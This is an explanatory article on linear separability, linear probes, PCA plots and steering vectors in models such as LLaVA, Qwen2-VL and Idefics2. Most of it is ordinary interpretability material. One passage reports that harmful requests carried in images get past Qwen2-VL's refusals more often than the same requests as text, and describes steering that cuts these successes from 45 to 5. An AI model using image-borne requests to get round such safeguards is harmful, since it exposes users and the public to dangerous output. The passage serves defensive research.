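# Linear separability of concepts across the layers of language and multimodal models

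## Layers, concept directions and linear separability

Two groups of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more) can divide them, with all of one group on one side and all of the other group on the other side. In research on language models, the points are activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer. A concept defines the groups, and here it means any property that a researcher can use to label activations, such as whether the answer is "yes", whether the statement is true, or whether the photograph shows a dog.

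In layers where a concept is linearly separable, a linear classifier can detect it from the activations. Separability may also affect steering, in which researchers change a model's output by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. The layers where separation is clearest vary between experiments. In the supplement to *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025), Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues plotted activations from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They found that activations for "yes" and "no" separated most clearly in the late layers, and suggested that this might be why steering worked better there. Experiments on other models and concepts have found the clearest separation, or the strongest steering, nearer the middle.

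### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a list of numbers for each token, the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace what it receives. It computes an update for each token and adds it, so the activation after any layer is a running sum of the embedding and all the updates so far. This running sum is the residual stream. For one token,

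h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The term a(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the sequence. The term m(ℓ) comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that works on each token's activation by itself once the attention update has gone in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, unroll the formula: h(ℓ) equals the embedding h(0) plus every a and m from layer 1 up to layer ℓ. They leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, because for a fixed input most of it folds into the neighbouring linear operations.

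Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a pattern added by layer 5 is still in the sum at layer 30 unless something in between has added its opposite. The pattern may still be hard to recover. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that each layer receives only the current total and cannot access an earlier layer's output separately. Some newer designs keep the earlier outputs separate so that later layers can use them individually, but LLaVA's language model uses the ordinary running sum. Separability in such a model can rise with depth if layers strengthen a concept's pattern, or fall if they add unrelated material along the same directions.

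The model normalises the last layer's activation and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each possible next token. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as softmax(W·LN(h(L))), where W is the unembedding, LN is the normalisation and h(L) is the activation at the last of the L layers. Apart from the normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the last layer's activation. They are not a linear function of any earlier activation, because an activation at layer 12 of 32, for example, must first pass through twenty more layers of attention and MLPs, which are not linear.

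A LLaVA-style multimodal model puts images into this same stream. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the first LLaVA from two existing networks, the image encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna. CLIP turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors. A connector, in this first version a single trainable matrix, converts each vector into one of the same length as a word embedding. Liu and colleagues first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with CLIP and Vicuna frozen. They then trained the connector and Vicuna together on examples of instructions and answers about images, keeping CLIP frozen.

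*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presents LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5. The model has a two-layer MLP as its connector and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes how CLIP turns an image of that size into a 24 by 24 grid, which gives 576 image tokens. These enter the language model in one sequence with the question's tokens, so when the question is short, most positions in the sequence hold image tokens. The same attention and MLPs act on every position, and attention can carry information from the image positions to the position where the answer will appear.

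The language model in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers. The early layers are roughly the first eleven, and the middle layers are roughly the next ten. The late layers are roughly the final eleven, and "last layer" means only layer 32.

### Boundaries, probes and projections

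Take activations of d numbers each, some with the label A and some with the label B. The two concepts are linearly separable on that set if there is a vector w of d numbers and a single number b, the threshold, such that

w·h + b > 0 for every activation h in B, and w·h + b < 0 for every activation h in A.

The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and b sets how far the boundary lies from the origin. Only the component of h along w affects the score, so variation in the activation's other d − 1 dimensions makes no difference. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) state essentially the same condition in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, with "queen" on one side and "king" on the other.

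One stray activation is enough to break separability in this strict sense, so researchers usually report the accuracy of a linear probe instead. They keep the model fixed, train a classifier of the form w·h + b on some of its activations, and test it on activations that were not in the training set. Lee and colleagues credit Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio with establishing the method in 2017. A common way to find w and b is logistic regression, which passes the score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. If a linear probe does poorly, the activations may still hold the information in some other form. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by White and co-workers in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

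A PCA projection helps researchers visualise activations, but it does not test whether concepts are linearly separable. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting each activation by its position on the first two directions reduces 4,096 dimensions to two. PCA does not use the concept labels, which researchers add afterwards by colouring the points.

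A probe can separate two classes that look mixed in a plot, as a small invented dataset shows. Each point has three coordinates. The first is centred at −1 for class A and +1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each class. The other two are unrelated to class and have a standard deviation of 10. A probe with w = (1, 0, 0) and b = 0 places the boundary ten standard deviations from the centre of each class, so the chance that a new point falls on the wrong side is about one in 10²³.

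PCA ranks directions by variance. Each unrelated axis has a variance of 100. The class axis has a variance of 1.01, of which 1 comes from the gap between the classes and 0.01 from the spread within them. The first two components are therefore the two unrelated axes, or some rotation of them, and together they account for 99.5 per cent of the variance. A plot of these components shows one round cloud with the A and B points thoroughly mixed, because it leaves out the class axis, the only direction in which the classes differ.

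If a straight line divides two classes in a PCA plot, the classes are also linearly separable in the full space, because every line in the plot corresponds to a hyperplane there. Clear separation in a plot is therefore good evidence that the plotted data are separable, but overlap is hardly any evidence that they are not. This makes it hard to compare layers using PCA plots. Two classes may move apart from one layer to the next because they have become more separable, or because the difference between them makes up a larger share of the total variation, even though a linear probe would have scored 100 per cent at both layers.

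Something similar happened in a real model. *AIM* (2026), a method for making multimodal models forget particular people, relies on PCA plots in which responses about visual perception and responses about identity occupy different regions after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). The two groups were already distinguishable in the same plot before fine-tuning, so the plots alone could not establish what the training had changed. Measurements showed that the distance between the groups' centres grew modestly, from 40.7 to 46.4, while the first principal component became almost parallel to the line between the centres. The cosine of the angle between them rose from 0.647 to 0.985, where 1 means the same direction; in the toy dataset it is near zero. The Fisher criterion, which compares the gap between groups with the spread within them, rose from 1.52 to 19.38, far more than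 the change in distance alone would suggest.

Printing a classifier's accuracy next to the plot is a simple precaution. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) does this for activations related to social bias about age, appearance and nationality, and the accuracy of its logistic regression jumps between layers 7 and 13.

### Separability by dimension alone

The opposite error is to treat any separating boundary as a discovery. In d dimensions, any d + 1 points are linearly separable however they are labeled, as long as no single hyperplane contains them all. In a plane, for example, a line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two.

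In higher dimensions, the proof starts by appending a 1 to each point's list of numbers. The d + 1 extended lists are then linearly independent, and w and b together contain d + 1 unknowns, so the equations w·h + b = y have a solution for any choice of y at each point. Setting y to +1 for the points in B and −1 for the points in A gives a solution that defines a separating boundary. The argument holds for any assignment of labels, including a random one.

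For activations of 4,096 numbers, the guarantee of linear separability covers up to 4,097 examples. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem shows that random labels on twice as many points, 2(d + 1) or 8,194, still have an even chance of being separable. Steering experiments often use far fewer examples, and Khayatan and colleagues computed their steering vectors from a few hundred. At every layer, some hyperplane will perfectly separate a set of that size, whether the labels are "yes" and "no" or something arbitrary, such as whether a question came from an odd- or even-numbered page.

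A probe that has only used spare dimensions to fit its training labels does no better than chance on held-out activations. With 256 held-out examples in two equal classes, a chance score will nearly always fall between 44 and 56 per cent. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang added another check, the control task, which compares a probe trained on the real labels with the same kind of probe trained on arbitrary ones. A clean PCA plot is also some evidence of separability. In two dimensions, a line is guaranteed to fit arbitrary labels for at most three points, so a line that separates several hundred is unlikely to be due to chance.

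Some researchers reduce the number of dimensions before they train the probe. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) has fewer example words for a concept than an activation has dimensions. With K example words, it projects the activations onto K/2 principal components, then trains the probe to separate those words from other words in the same sentences. Linear separation is then no longer guaranteed, since K points are more than K/2 + 1. However, the projection may remove a concept that lies along a direction of small variance, which is a milder form of the problem in the toy dataset.

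Another approach is to measure how easily a boundary can be found, rather than whether one exists. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model work through nested true-or-false expressions one step at a time. At chosen moments, they took the activations for 256 expressions and grouped them by whether a particular sub-expression was true. Their measure, manifold capacity, is 2 divided by the number of random dimensions one would have to keep for the two groups to remain separable. The fewer dimensions needed, the higher the capacity and the better separated the groups. Calculating it doesn't require training a probe.

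At layer 20, the capacity for a sub-expression peaked just before the model wrote down its value, then fell back close to the level for random data. A trained probe, however, had accuracy above 90 per cent through the next two steps of the problem. Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model still retains the information, and high capacity as a sign that the information is ready for use in the next computation. This interpretation rests on small and medium-sized models solving problems with a fixed structure. Even without it, the measurements show that "more separable" has at least two meanings, which do not always change together, and that separability varies from token to token as well as from layer to layer.

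### Why adding a vector might work

The usual steering vector is a difference of two averages. To push answers from concept A towards concept B, Khayatan and colleagues take the mean of the activations for B at some layer, subtract the mean of the activations for A at the same layer, and call the result s. (Contrastive activation addition, a well-known method for text-only models, averages such differences over matched pairs of prompts.) While the model runs, they replace each activation h at that layer with

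h' = h + αs

and let the remaining layers carry on from h'. The number α is the steering strength, and their default is 1. At that strength the average A activation lands exactly on the average B activation.

Suppose now that a boundary with vector w and threshold b separates the two groups completely. The score w·h + b is positive for every member of B and so also for B's mean; by the same reasoning it is negative for A's mean. Subtract one from the other and it follows that w·s is positive. The score of a shifted activation is

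w·h' + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·s)

so any positive α moves every activation towards the B side, and moves them all by the same amount. An activation from A crosses the boundary once α exceeds −(w·h + b)/(w·s). If the later layers tell A from B by something like this score, the output should change with it. That is the whole case for expecting steering to work where concepts are separable, and the "if" carries most of the weight. The later layers may depend on other features of the activation, or react badly to an h' unlike anything that arises in normal use.

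Separability also gives little indication of how strongly to apply a vector. *Shifting Perspectives* notes that a strength of 1 may be too weak to matter for its bias vectors, or so strong that it does damage. It tests strengths from −2 to 2 on the best two layers.

The boundary's vector w and the steering vector s can also point in different directions. In the toy dataset, with 100 points from each class, the class means differ by 2 on the class axis and, by chance, typically by about 1.4 on each of the two unrelated axes. Together, these chance differences tilt s about 45 degrees away from the class axis. Classifying new points by their position along s would be about 54 per cent accurate, compared with almost 100 per cent for the probe. But s still works as a steering vector, because adding it moves class A from −1 to +1 on the class axis, and the shifts it causes on the unrelated axes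 are small compared with the spread of 10 there. With 10,000 points per class, the tilt shrinks to about 6 degrees.

More data will not remove a bias in a concept direction that comes from the choice of examples. If the "yes" questions are mostly about animals and the "no" questions mostly about vehicles, the difference between their mean activations also reflects the difference between animals and vehicles. Adding it to an activation then shifts the activation along both distinctions.

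### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes and steering vectors are based on a more general idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The modern wording goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which used a standard example from research on word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had their own direction. "Linear" refers to the form in which the model stores a concept, which may itself be a complicated function of the input. For example, working out whether a sentence is sarcastic may take many non-linear steps.

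On this view, researchers can measure how strongly a concept is present by projecting an activation onto the concept's direction, and they can change its strength by adding a multiple of that direction. If h is the activation, v is the direction and h·v is the reading, Lee and colleagues show that adding αv to h raises the reading by α times the squared length of v.

The hypothesis has a strong and a weak form, a distinction Lee and colleagues take from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith. In the strong form, all the features a model uses are directions, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them. In the weak form, some features are directions.

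The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent every concept as a direction, is probably false. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found recurrent networks, an older type of model, that stored a token's position in concentric layers like an onion's. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

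The circle of weekdays also shows that separability is a weaker property than representation by a direction. Because the seven points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a probe for "Wednesday" would work, but no line in that plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more broadly that the hypothesis combines several distinct claims, and that measuring a concept and intervening on it have different geometries.

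The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. If a concept turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that the hypothesis only covers some concepts. Most researchers still rely on this form. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the basis for steering vectors, but notes that in practice directions drift from layer to layer and magnitudes may saturate. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many of them cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method without checking that it holds for the layer and concept they study.

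Their remedy is to make claims testable by limiting each to one model, one location in that model, one concept and one dataset. The claim then states that some linear readout predicts the concept from the activations with an average error below a stated tolerance. They specify all four because results have varied with each. Models have different activation spaces, so a finding in one may not hold in another. Location matters because most of the mathematical theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers. The same name can also refer to different concepts. For example, "gender" has meant the step from "king" to "queen" in one experiment and stereotypes about nurses in another. Results also depend on the data. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection but under 30 per cent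 in a larger one.

Lee and colleagues also ask researchers to say whether they are claiming that the concept has become linearly readable at the chosen place or that the model uses it there. A probe cannot establish that the model uses the concept, so that claim calls for an intervention such as steering.

The claim "yes and no are linearly separable in LLaVA" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that a linear probe on the activations after layer 29 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, at the token just before the answer, distinguishes "yes" from "no" on new questions from a named dataset with an error rate of at most 5 per cent. Claiming that the model uses this difference would also require showing that shifting the same activations by αs changes its answer from "yes" to "no".

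## Yes and no answers in LLaVA

Khayatan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. Their questions come from VQAv2, a dataset of photographs, questions about them and human answers. The dataset has three answer types: yes/no, number and "other", which includes colours and objects. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, they compare the activations for three pairs of answers: "yes" and "no", "1" and "3", and "white" and "black".

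The concept in each case is the answer, whatever the photograph shows. A later section covers image content, including ImageNet classes in LLaVA-Next. In the paper's notation, an output word's activation is the one from which the model computes that word's logits. The answer's activation is therefore at the token just before it, when the model has processed the image and the question but has not written anything. VQAv2 pairs questions with two similar photographs that call for different answers. This gives some protection against biased examples, because the "yes" questions are less likely to differ in topic from the "no" questions.

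### The plots from layer 1 to layer 29

Khayatan and colleagues made PCA plots for "yes" and "no" at layers 1, 3, 11, 19, 25 and 29, and for the number and colour pairs at layers 11, 19, 25 and 29. They found that all three pairs separate more clearly with depth, until a straight line can almost divide them.

The activations also grow with depth. The horizontal axis of the yes/no plot runs from about −0.2 to 0.3 at layer 1, from −4 to 6 at layer 11 and from −40 to 80 at layer 29, so its range increases more than 200-fold. This growth alone does not affect separability, because if every point moves 200 times further from the origin, the old boundary still works once its threshold is rescaled. However, a steering vector much larger than the activations at layer 1 would barely change those at layer 29. A difference of means taken at the layer being steered adjusts for this automatically.

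Khayatan and colleagues concluded from the plots that the linear representation hypothesis holds, to some extent, for multimodal models. They also suggested that the clearer separation in deep layers might explain why steering works better there than in early layers. In the main text of an earlier version, they presented the plots as validating the hypothesis. They were more careful in the version published at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, where they limited the claim of near-separability to "at least" the last layers.

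The evidence consists of plots, without classifier scores. The plots support the claim about late layers, where the groups separate, but the overlap in earlier layers is much weaker evidence that "yes" and "no" are not linearly separable there. At layer 1, the overlap probably reflects a real lack of information, since one layer of attention is very unlikely to be enough to find the relevant part of the picture and work out an answer. At layer 11 or 19, however, a linear probe might already distinguish "yes" from "no" well.

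The plots also cover only six of the model's 32 layers, with nothing between 11 and 19 and nothing after 29. They would look much the same whether separability rose steadily to the last layer or levelled off around layer 20, so they can't be used to locate a peak. They also leave out the last layer, where Khayatan and colleagues steered these answers.

### Turning "yes" into "no"

Khayatan and colleagues computed the steering vector from last-layer activations by subtracting the "yes" mean from the "no" mean. They then ran LLaVA on 5,000 random validation questions and added this vector at strength 1 to the last-layer activation of every token. They applied it to all the questions, including those about numbers and colours, to see whether it changed answers it was not meant to affect. They repeated the procedure to steer answers from "1" to "3" and from "white" to "black".

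| Steering at LLaVA's last layer | Accuracy on yes/no questions (%) | Accuracy on number questions (%) | Accuracy on other questions (%) | Change in original answer | Change in target answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.82 | 58.47 | 71.10 | – | – |
| "Yes" to "no" | 69.03 | 56.82 | 68.99 | −828 | +828 |
| "1" to "3" | 90.71 | 54.52 | 71.12 | −215 | +144 |
| "White" to "black" | 90.40 | 58.42 | 58.36 | −98 | +441 |

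The yes-to-no vector changed 828 answers, while accuracy on number questions and on other questions fell by only about two points. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell by 22 points. Some drop is a sign that the steering worked, because changing a correct "yes" to "no" makes the answer wrong. LLaVA gave 1,861 yes/no answers before steering, so the vector changed about 44 per cent of them, and accuracy would have fallen by about 44 points if each changed answer had gone from fully right to fully wrong. The drop was probably smaller because steering corrected some mistaken "yes" answers and because VQAv2 gives partial credit to an answer that only a few of its ten annotators gave.

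Of the other two vectors, the one from "1" to "3" removed 215 ones but added only 144 threes, so at least 71 of the ones must have become something else. The colour vector removed 98 "white" answers but added 441 "black" ones, so some 340 of the new "black" answers replaced something other than "white". Accuracy on the "other" questions dropped by almost 13 points as a result. The vector seems to have made the model answer "black" wherever that was at all plausible.

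Yes/no questions are an easy test because they have only two likely answers, so making "no" more likely looks the same as converting "yes" into "no". The difference is visible with colours, where there are a dozen alternatives. An earlier version of the paper lists imperfect targeting among its limitations, since a shift from "yes" to "no" should ideally affect only questions that the model had answered with "yes".

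The same method can push the model towards a whole type of answer. Khayatan and colleagues subtracted the mean for random examples from the mean for examples of the target type. On a smaller set of questions, yes/no answers rose from 366 to 557 and number answers from 122 to 201. Steering towards "other" raised those answers only from 494 to 501. That type has no characteristic answer, so its mean may not have a distinct direction.

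They also searched for steering directions without choosing the answers in advance. They grouped the activations with K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a set number of clusters, and took the difference between every two cluster centres as a candidate vector. They tried each candidate on the model and kept those that most strongly favoured a few specific answers. One turned 181 of 204 "yes" answers into "no" and lowered accuracy on the other two types of question by less than one point. Another produced 162 more answers of "red", but also about 20 more each of "white", "brown", "black" and "orange", and lowered accuracy on the "other" questions by nearly 38 points. These are best cases, since the search keeps the vectors with the largest effects, but they show that a direction found without answer labels can closely match the one between "yes" and "no".

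### Layer, strength, sample size and tokens

Khayatan and colleagues repeated the steering at different layers, computing a new vector from each layer's activations. Steering changed more of the intended answers at deeper layers. In the last few layers the vector also became more selective, with little change in accuracy on other types of question or in the number of answers of each type. They use "more effective in deeper layers" to describe both results.

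The sweep agrees with the plots, but clearer separation is only one possible reason for the trend. A vector added late also passes through fewer layers that could dilute or distort it. And the last layer has to separate answer words whatever happens before it, as the next section explains. The default steering strength of 1 may also have been too low in the middle of the model, if the distance between the two means there is small compared with the spread of the activations.

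Khayatan and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength, over a range from roughly 0.5 to 2, made the model give the target answer more often, but also made it give that answer to questions for which the original answer had never been correct. When they steered towards a type of answer and increased the strength further, the model gave more answers of that type but with less variety, repeating a few far more than the rest.

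Fifty examples were enough for the vectors to have an effect, and the results levelled off after about 500. A probe trained on 50 examples could fit arbitrary labels, but these vectors are differences of means, which don't require fitting a boundary. The early levelling-off suggests that the difference between the answers is large compared with random variation between examples.

The last comparison varied which tokens were steered. Adding the vector to every token, including the image tokens, had the greatest effect, followed by steering only the text tokens. Steering only the tokens that the model generates did very little, but also steering the last token of the prompt restored much of the effect. This is because the model computes the first word of its answer from the activation of the prompt's last token, and for a question like "Is the dog asleep?" the first word is the whole answer.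 Steering only the generated tokens is therefore too late to change it.

Image tokens can influence the answer only through attention, and there is no attention after the last layer. Steering them at that layer therefore cannot change the first word of the answer. Any advantage that steering every token gains from the image tokens must come from earlier layers, where attention can still carry the vector's effect from the image positions to the position where the model forms its answer.

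### Captions, gender and safety

For longer outputs, the last layer was no longer the best choice. Khayatan and colleagues also steered LLaVA's captions for photographs from COCO, a captioning dataset, towards mentions of colours, places or feelings. The 20th layer, in the middle third of the model, worked best on a validation set. They computed each steering vector by subtracting the mean for random captions from the mean for captions that contained a word from the target style's list. Across 3,000 images, steering increased the number of captions with colours from 1,309 to 2,561 and with places from 430 to 796, but captions with feelings rose only from 2 to 48.

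A plausible reason for the difference is that a caption has many words, while these answers have one. A vector added at the last layer makes the same few words more likely at every step, whether or not they fit the sentence. If the vector is added at layer 20 instead, the model has twelve more layers in which to combine the shift towards colour with the noun it is about to describe. The strength tests give this explanation some support even at the chosen layer. When the strength rose much above 1, the captions' scores on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell sharply, and the model sometimes only repeated one or two words of the target style.

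A single vector was also too coarse for changing captions. Khayatan and colleagues tried to replace words such as "man" and "woman" with words such as "person" and "child", and compared one overall difference of means with a set of finer vectors. To get the finer vectors, they split the gendered and neutral examples into five K-means clusters each and shifted each gendered cluster towards the most similar neutral one. In LLaVA, the single vector made 232 of 794 gendered captions neutral, while the finer vectors made 632 neutral. The finer vectors also did better in two other multimodal models, though by less: 315 against 237 of 815 captions in Idefics2, and 300 against 134 of 926 in Qwen2-VL. The gendered captions may be separable from the neutral ones as a group, but the best direction in which to shift them differs from one part of the group to another.

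To make Qwen2-VL refuse more harmful requests, Khayatan and colleagues steered it at layer 19, about two-thirds of the way through the 28 layers in the small versions of the model. They used MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests in which the image carries the harmful part. Of 733 requests, 358 succeeded with the harmful image, but only 105 succeeded when the same requests came as text with a blank image. Khayatan and colleagues averaged the activations for refused text requests, subtracted the average for successful image requests, and added the result while the model answered new image requests. The number of successes in 100 attempts fell from 45 to 5. The model still answered 97 of 100 harmless questions about how to prevent the same activities. The other three responses also contained useful advice, but the automatic check counted them as refusals because they included a phrase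 such as "not acceptable".

The steering works, but it is less certain why, because every example on one side had a harmful image and every example on the other had a blank one. The vector therefore mixes two differences, refusing versus complying and a blank image versus a detailed one. The steering might work partly by making the model treat the picture as if it were blank. The choice of layer is also hard to compare with LLaVA's because both the model and the task are different. LLaVA was unsuitable for this test because it hardly ever refused, even when the request came as text.

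In a later paper from the same group, *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-1.5 at layer 15 for safety and at layer 14 to reduce hallucinations (answers that the image does not support). The group thus used the last layer to swap one short answer for another, and these middle layers of the same model to change broader behaviour.

Parekh and colleagues also identify a problem with fixed vectors that changing the layer would not solve. To be safe, a model should refuse a request for illegal instructions but answer a question about medication by suggesting a doctor, and a vector averaged over both cases points towards neither response. They instead computed a separate vector for each input by appending examples of the desired and undesired behaviour to the prompt and taking the difference between the resulting activations. Since nobody can write such examples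 for every new question, they trained a small network to predict the vector from the model's activation at the last token of the question. The predicted vectors worked better than a fixed mean vector on both tasks. For safety, the network read the activation at layer 30, but they added the vector much earlier, at layer 15.

### Qwen2-VL and Idefics2

Khayatan and colleagues also tried the three answer swaps in the two other models, at layer 23 of Qwen2-VL and layer 25 of Idefics2, which are both late layers but not the last. In each model, the yes-to-no vector again changed most of the answers it was meant to change, with about 900 fewer "yes" answers and about 900 more "no" answers, but it also changed a great many others.

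| Model and layer | Steering | Accuracy on number questions (%) | Accuracy on other questions (%) | Yes/no answers | Number answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, last | None | 58.47 | 71.10 | 1,861 | 687 | 2,349 |
| LLaVA-1.5, last | "Yes" to "no" | 56.82 | 68.99 | 1,884 | 695 | 2,294 |
| Qwen2-VL, 23 | None | 77.31 | 74.67 | 1,861 | 676 | 2,343 |
| Qwen2-VL, 23 | "Yes" to "no" | 58.37 | 40.83 | 3,034 | 608 | 1,176 |
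| Idefics2, 25 | None | 62.57 | 73.77 | 1,851 | 657 | 2,342 |
| Idefics2, 25 | "Yes" to "no" | 61.47 | 62.24 | 2,362 | 654 | 1,807 |

In Qwen2-VL, half of the answers about colours, objects and the like disappeared, and the number of yes/no answers rose by almost the same amount. The model had evidently begun to answer "no" to questions such as "What colour is the bus?", and its accuracy on those questions fell by 34 points. Idefics2 was less affected, but its accuracy still fell by more than 11 points. The number of answers of each type stayed almost constant in LLaVA but not in these two models, contrary to the paper's caption. In both models, the changes in "yes" and "no" cancel almost exactly, so those counts probably cover only the yes/no questions and leave out yes/no answers to other questions.

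Neither of the other swaps affected other types of question in this way, but they did more damage within their own type. Steering from "1" to "3" cut accuracy on number questions by 36 points in Qwen2-VL and 23 in Idefics2, compared with 4 in LLaVA. When steered from "white" to "black", Qwen2-VL gained 176 "black" answers and lost 92 "white" ones, a closer match than LLaVA's, while Idefics2 gained 396 and lost 95.

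The comparison changes both the model and the layer, so it doesn't establish that steering before the last layer causes spillover. Layers 23 and 25 do leave room for later layers to spread the effect, but the vector may instead be longer, relative to the gaps between competing answers, in Qwen2-VL than in LLaVA. Testing the last-layer vector in Qwen2-VL would help decide between the two explanations. In either case, a vector can change nearly every "yes" to "no" and still be a poor tool, because separability between two answers implies nothing about where the vector will send the activations for a third.

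### Concept shift vectors after fine-tuning

In the first half of the project, before the work on steering, Khayatan and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes a model's concepts and whether adding a vector could reproduce the change. They fine-tuned LLaVA on three sets of image descriptions: about 21,000 that mention colours, 27,000 that mention places and 5,000 that mention feelings. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small additions to the model's weight matrices.

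They then took the activations for a single word in the model's captions, such as "dog" or "bus", divided them into 20 clusters with K-means, and treated each cluster centre as a concept. To interpret a concept, they multiplied its vector by the unembedding matrix and listed the words with the highest logits. One concept for "bus", for example, might give "red", "street" and "tour". Two concepts count as similar if their lists share many words.

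A concept shift vector Δ describes how fine-tuning moves one of these concepts. It is the average change in activation from the original model to the fine-tuned model, taken over the pictures in one of the original model's clusters. The shifted concept is u + αΔ, where u is the centre of that cluster. In all three fine-tunings, most shifted concepts shared more words with their fine-tuned counterparts than the unshifted concepts did. Recovery of the fine-tuned concepts was better when the shifts for individual pictures pointed in similar directions, with correlations of 0.65 for colours, 0.58 for places and 0.45 for feelings.

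A short calculation shows what this recovery involves. The centre of a K-means cluster is the mean of its members, so u is the average of a(m). At a strength of 1,

u + Δ = average of a(m) + average of (b(m) − a(m)) = average of b(m).

The shifted concept is therefore the fine-tuned model's average activation for the same pictures. This explains why Khayatan and colleagues found that a strength of 1 was best or nearly best. It also means that recovery mainly tests whether pictures that form a cluster before fine-tuning still belong together afterwards.

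Khayatan and colleagues argue that recovery by a simple shift assumes that concepts are nearly linearly separable, and they cite the yes/no plots in support. But any two K-means clusters are linearly separable, because K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre and the boundary between two centres is the hyperplane halfway between them. Successful recovery therefore adds little to the evidence that "yes" and "no" are separable, since those labels come from outside the algorithm.

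Recovery did improve with depth. Khayatan and colleagues compared the word lists of shifted and unshifted concepts with those of the fine-tuned concepts at layers 1, 3, 19, 25, 29 and 31, and the shifted concepts had a larger advantage in deeper layers. To save memory, they ran this test on a different multimodal model with far fewer image tokens. An earlier version of the paper describes a model of this kind built on OPT-6.7B, a language model that also has 32 layers.

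This result has two simpler explanations than a second case of late layers being more linear. First, fine-tuning changes every layer's update a little, and these changes add up in the residual stream, so at layer 1 the two models have hardly diverged and there is little for a shift to recover. Second, the measure favours late layers because it reads concepts through the unembedding, which the model applies only to the last layer's activations. The words the unembedding assigns to an activation from layer 3 may mean very little.

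Khayatan and colleagues name the linearity assumption as their main limitation, since their method works only if models represent concepts as directions. They cite Engels and co-workers, who found the circle of weekdays, as evidence that some features are not directions. They suggest trying more sophisticated ways of measuring similarity and matching concepts between models. "Yes" and "no" would not reveal such a problem, because a straight line always connects two cluster means. Numbers might reveal it if a model arranged its answers from "1" to "10" along a curve, because adding the vector from "1" to "3" to the activation for a "4" would then lead away from the curve.

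## Why the last layer separates the next word

Khayatan and colleagues turned LLaVA's "yes" answers into "no" by adding a vector at the last layer, which their plots leave out. "Yes" and "no" must be linearly separable at that layer because of how a language model chooses a word, and this would be true even for a model with random weights.

### From the last activation to the answer

A token's logit is its row of the unembedding multiplied by the normalised activation at the last layer. LLaVA-1.5's language model descends from Llama 2, which normalises an activation h in two steps. It divides h by its root mean square r(h), a measure of its overall size, and then multiplies each entry by a fixed weight learned in training. Multiplying those weights into the unembedding beforehand gives the same logits, so let w_yes and w_no be the rows for the two answers with the weights already included.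 Then

logit(yes) − logit(no) = (w_yes − w_no)·h / r(h)

Since r(h) is always positive, the sign depends only on the margin, (w_yes − w_no)·h. The model ranks "yes" above "no" exactly when the margin is positive. This meets the definition of linear separability, with w = w_yes − w_no and a threshold of zero. If researchers label activations by the word the model outputs, every "yes" activation lies on one side of the boundary and every "no" activation on the other.

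The argument applies when the model always outputs the token with the highest logit and each answer corresponds to only one token. A model that samples at random will sometimes output the less likely word. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens with different rows, so if a label covers both, a single flat boundary may no longer be enough.

The boundary comes from the model's own weights and does not depend on spare dimensions, so it works for any number of examples, including new ones. It may still be invisible in a PCA projection, like the class axis in the earlier toy dataset.

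Dividing by r(h) is harmless only because the threshold is zero. For a simplified model, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves that normalisation can make true and false samples linearly separable when they were not before. Both have the same score along a certain direction, but their activations differ in length, so dividing by length gives them different scores that a threshold can separate. Whether a concept like truth is linearly separable can therefore depend on whether researchers take activations before or after the final normalisation.

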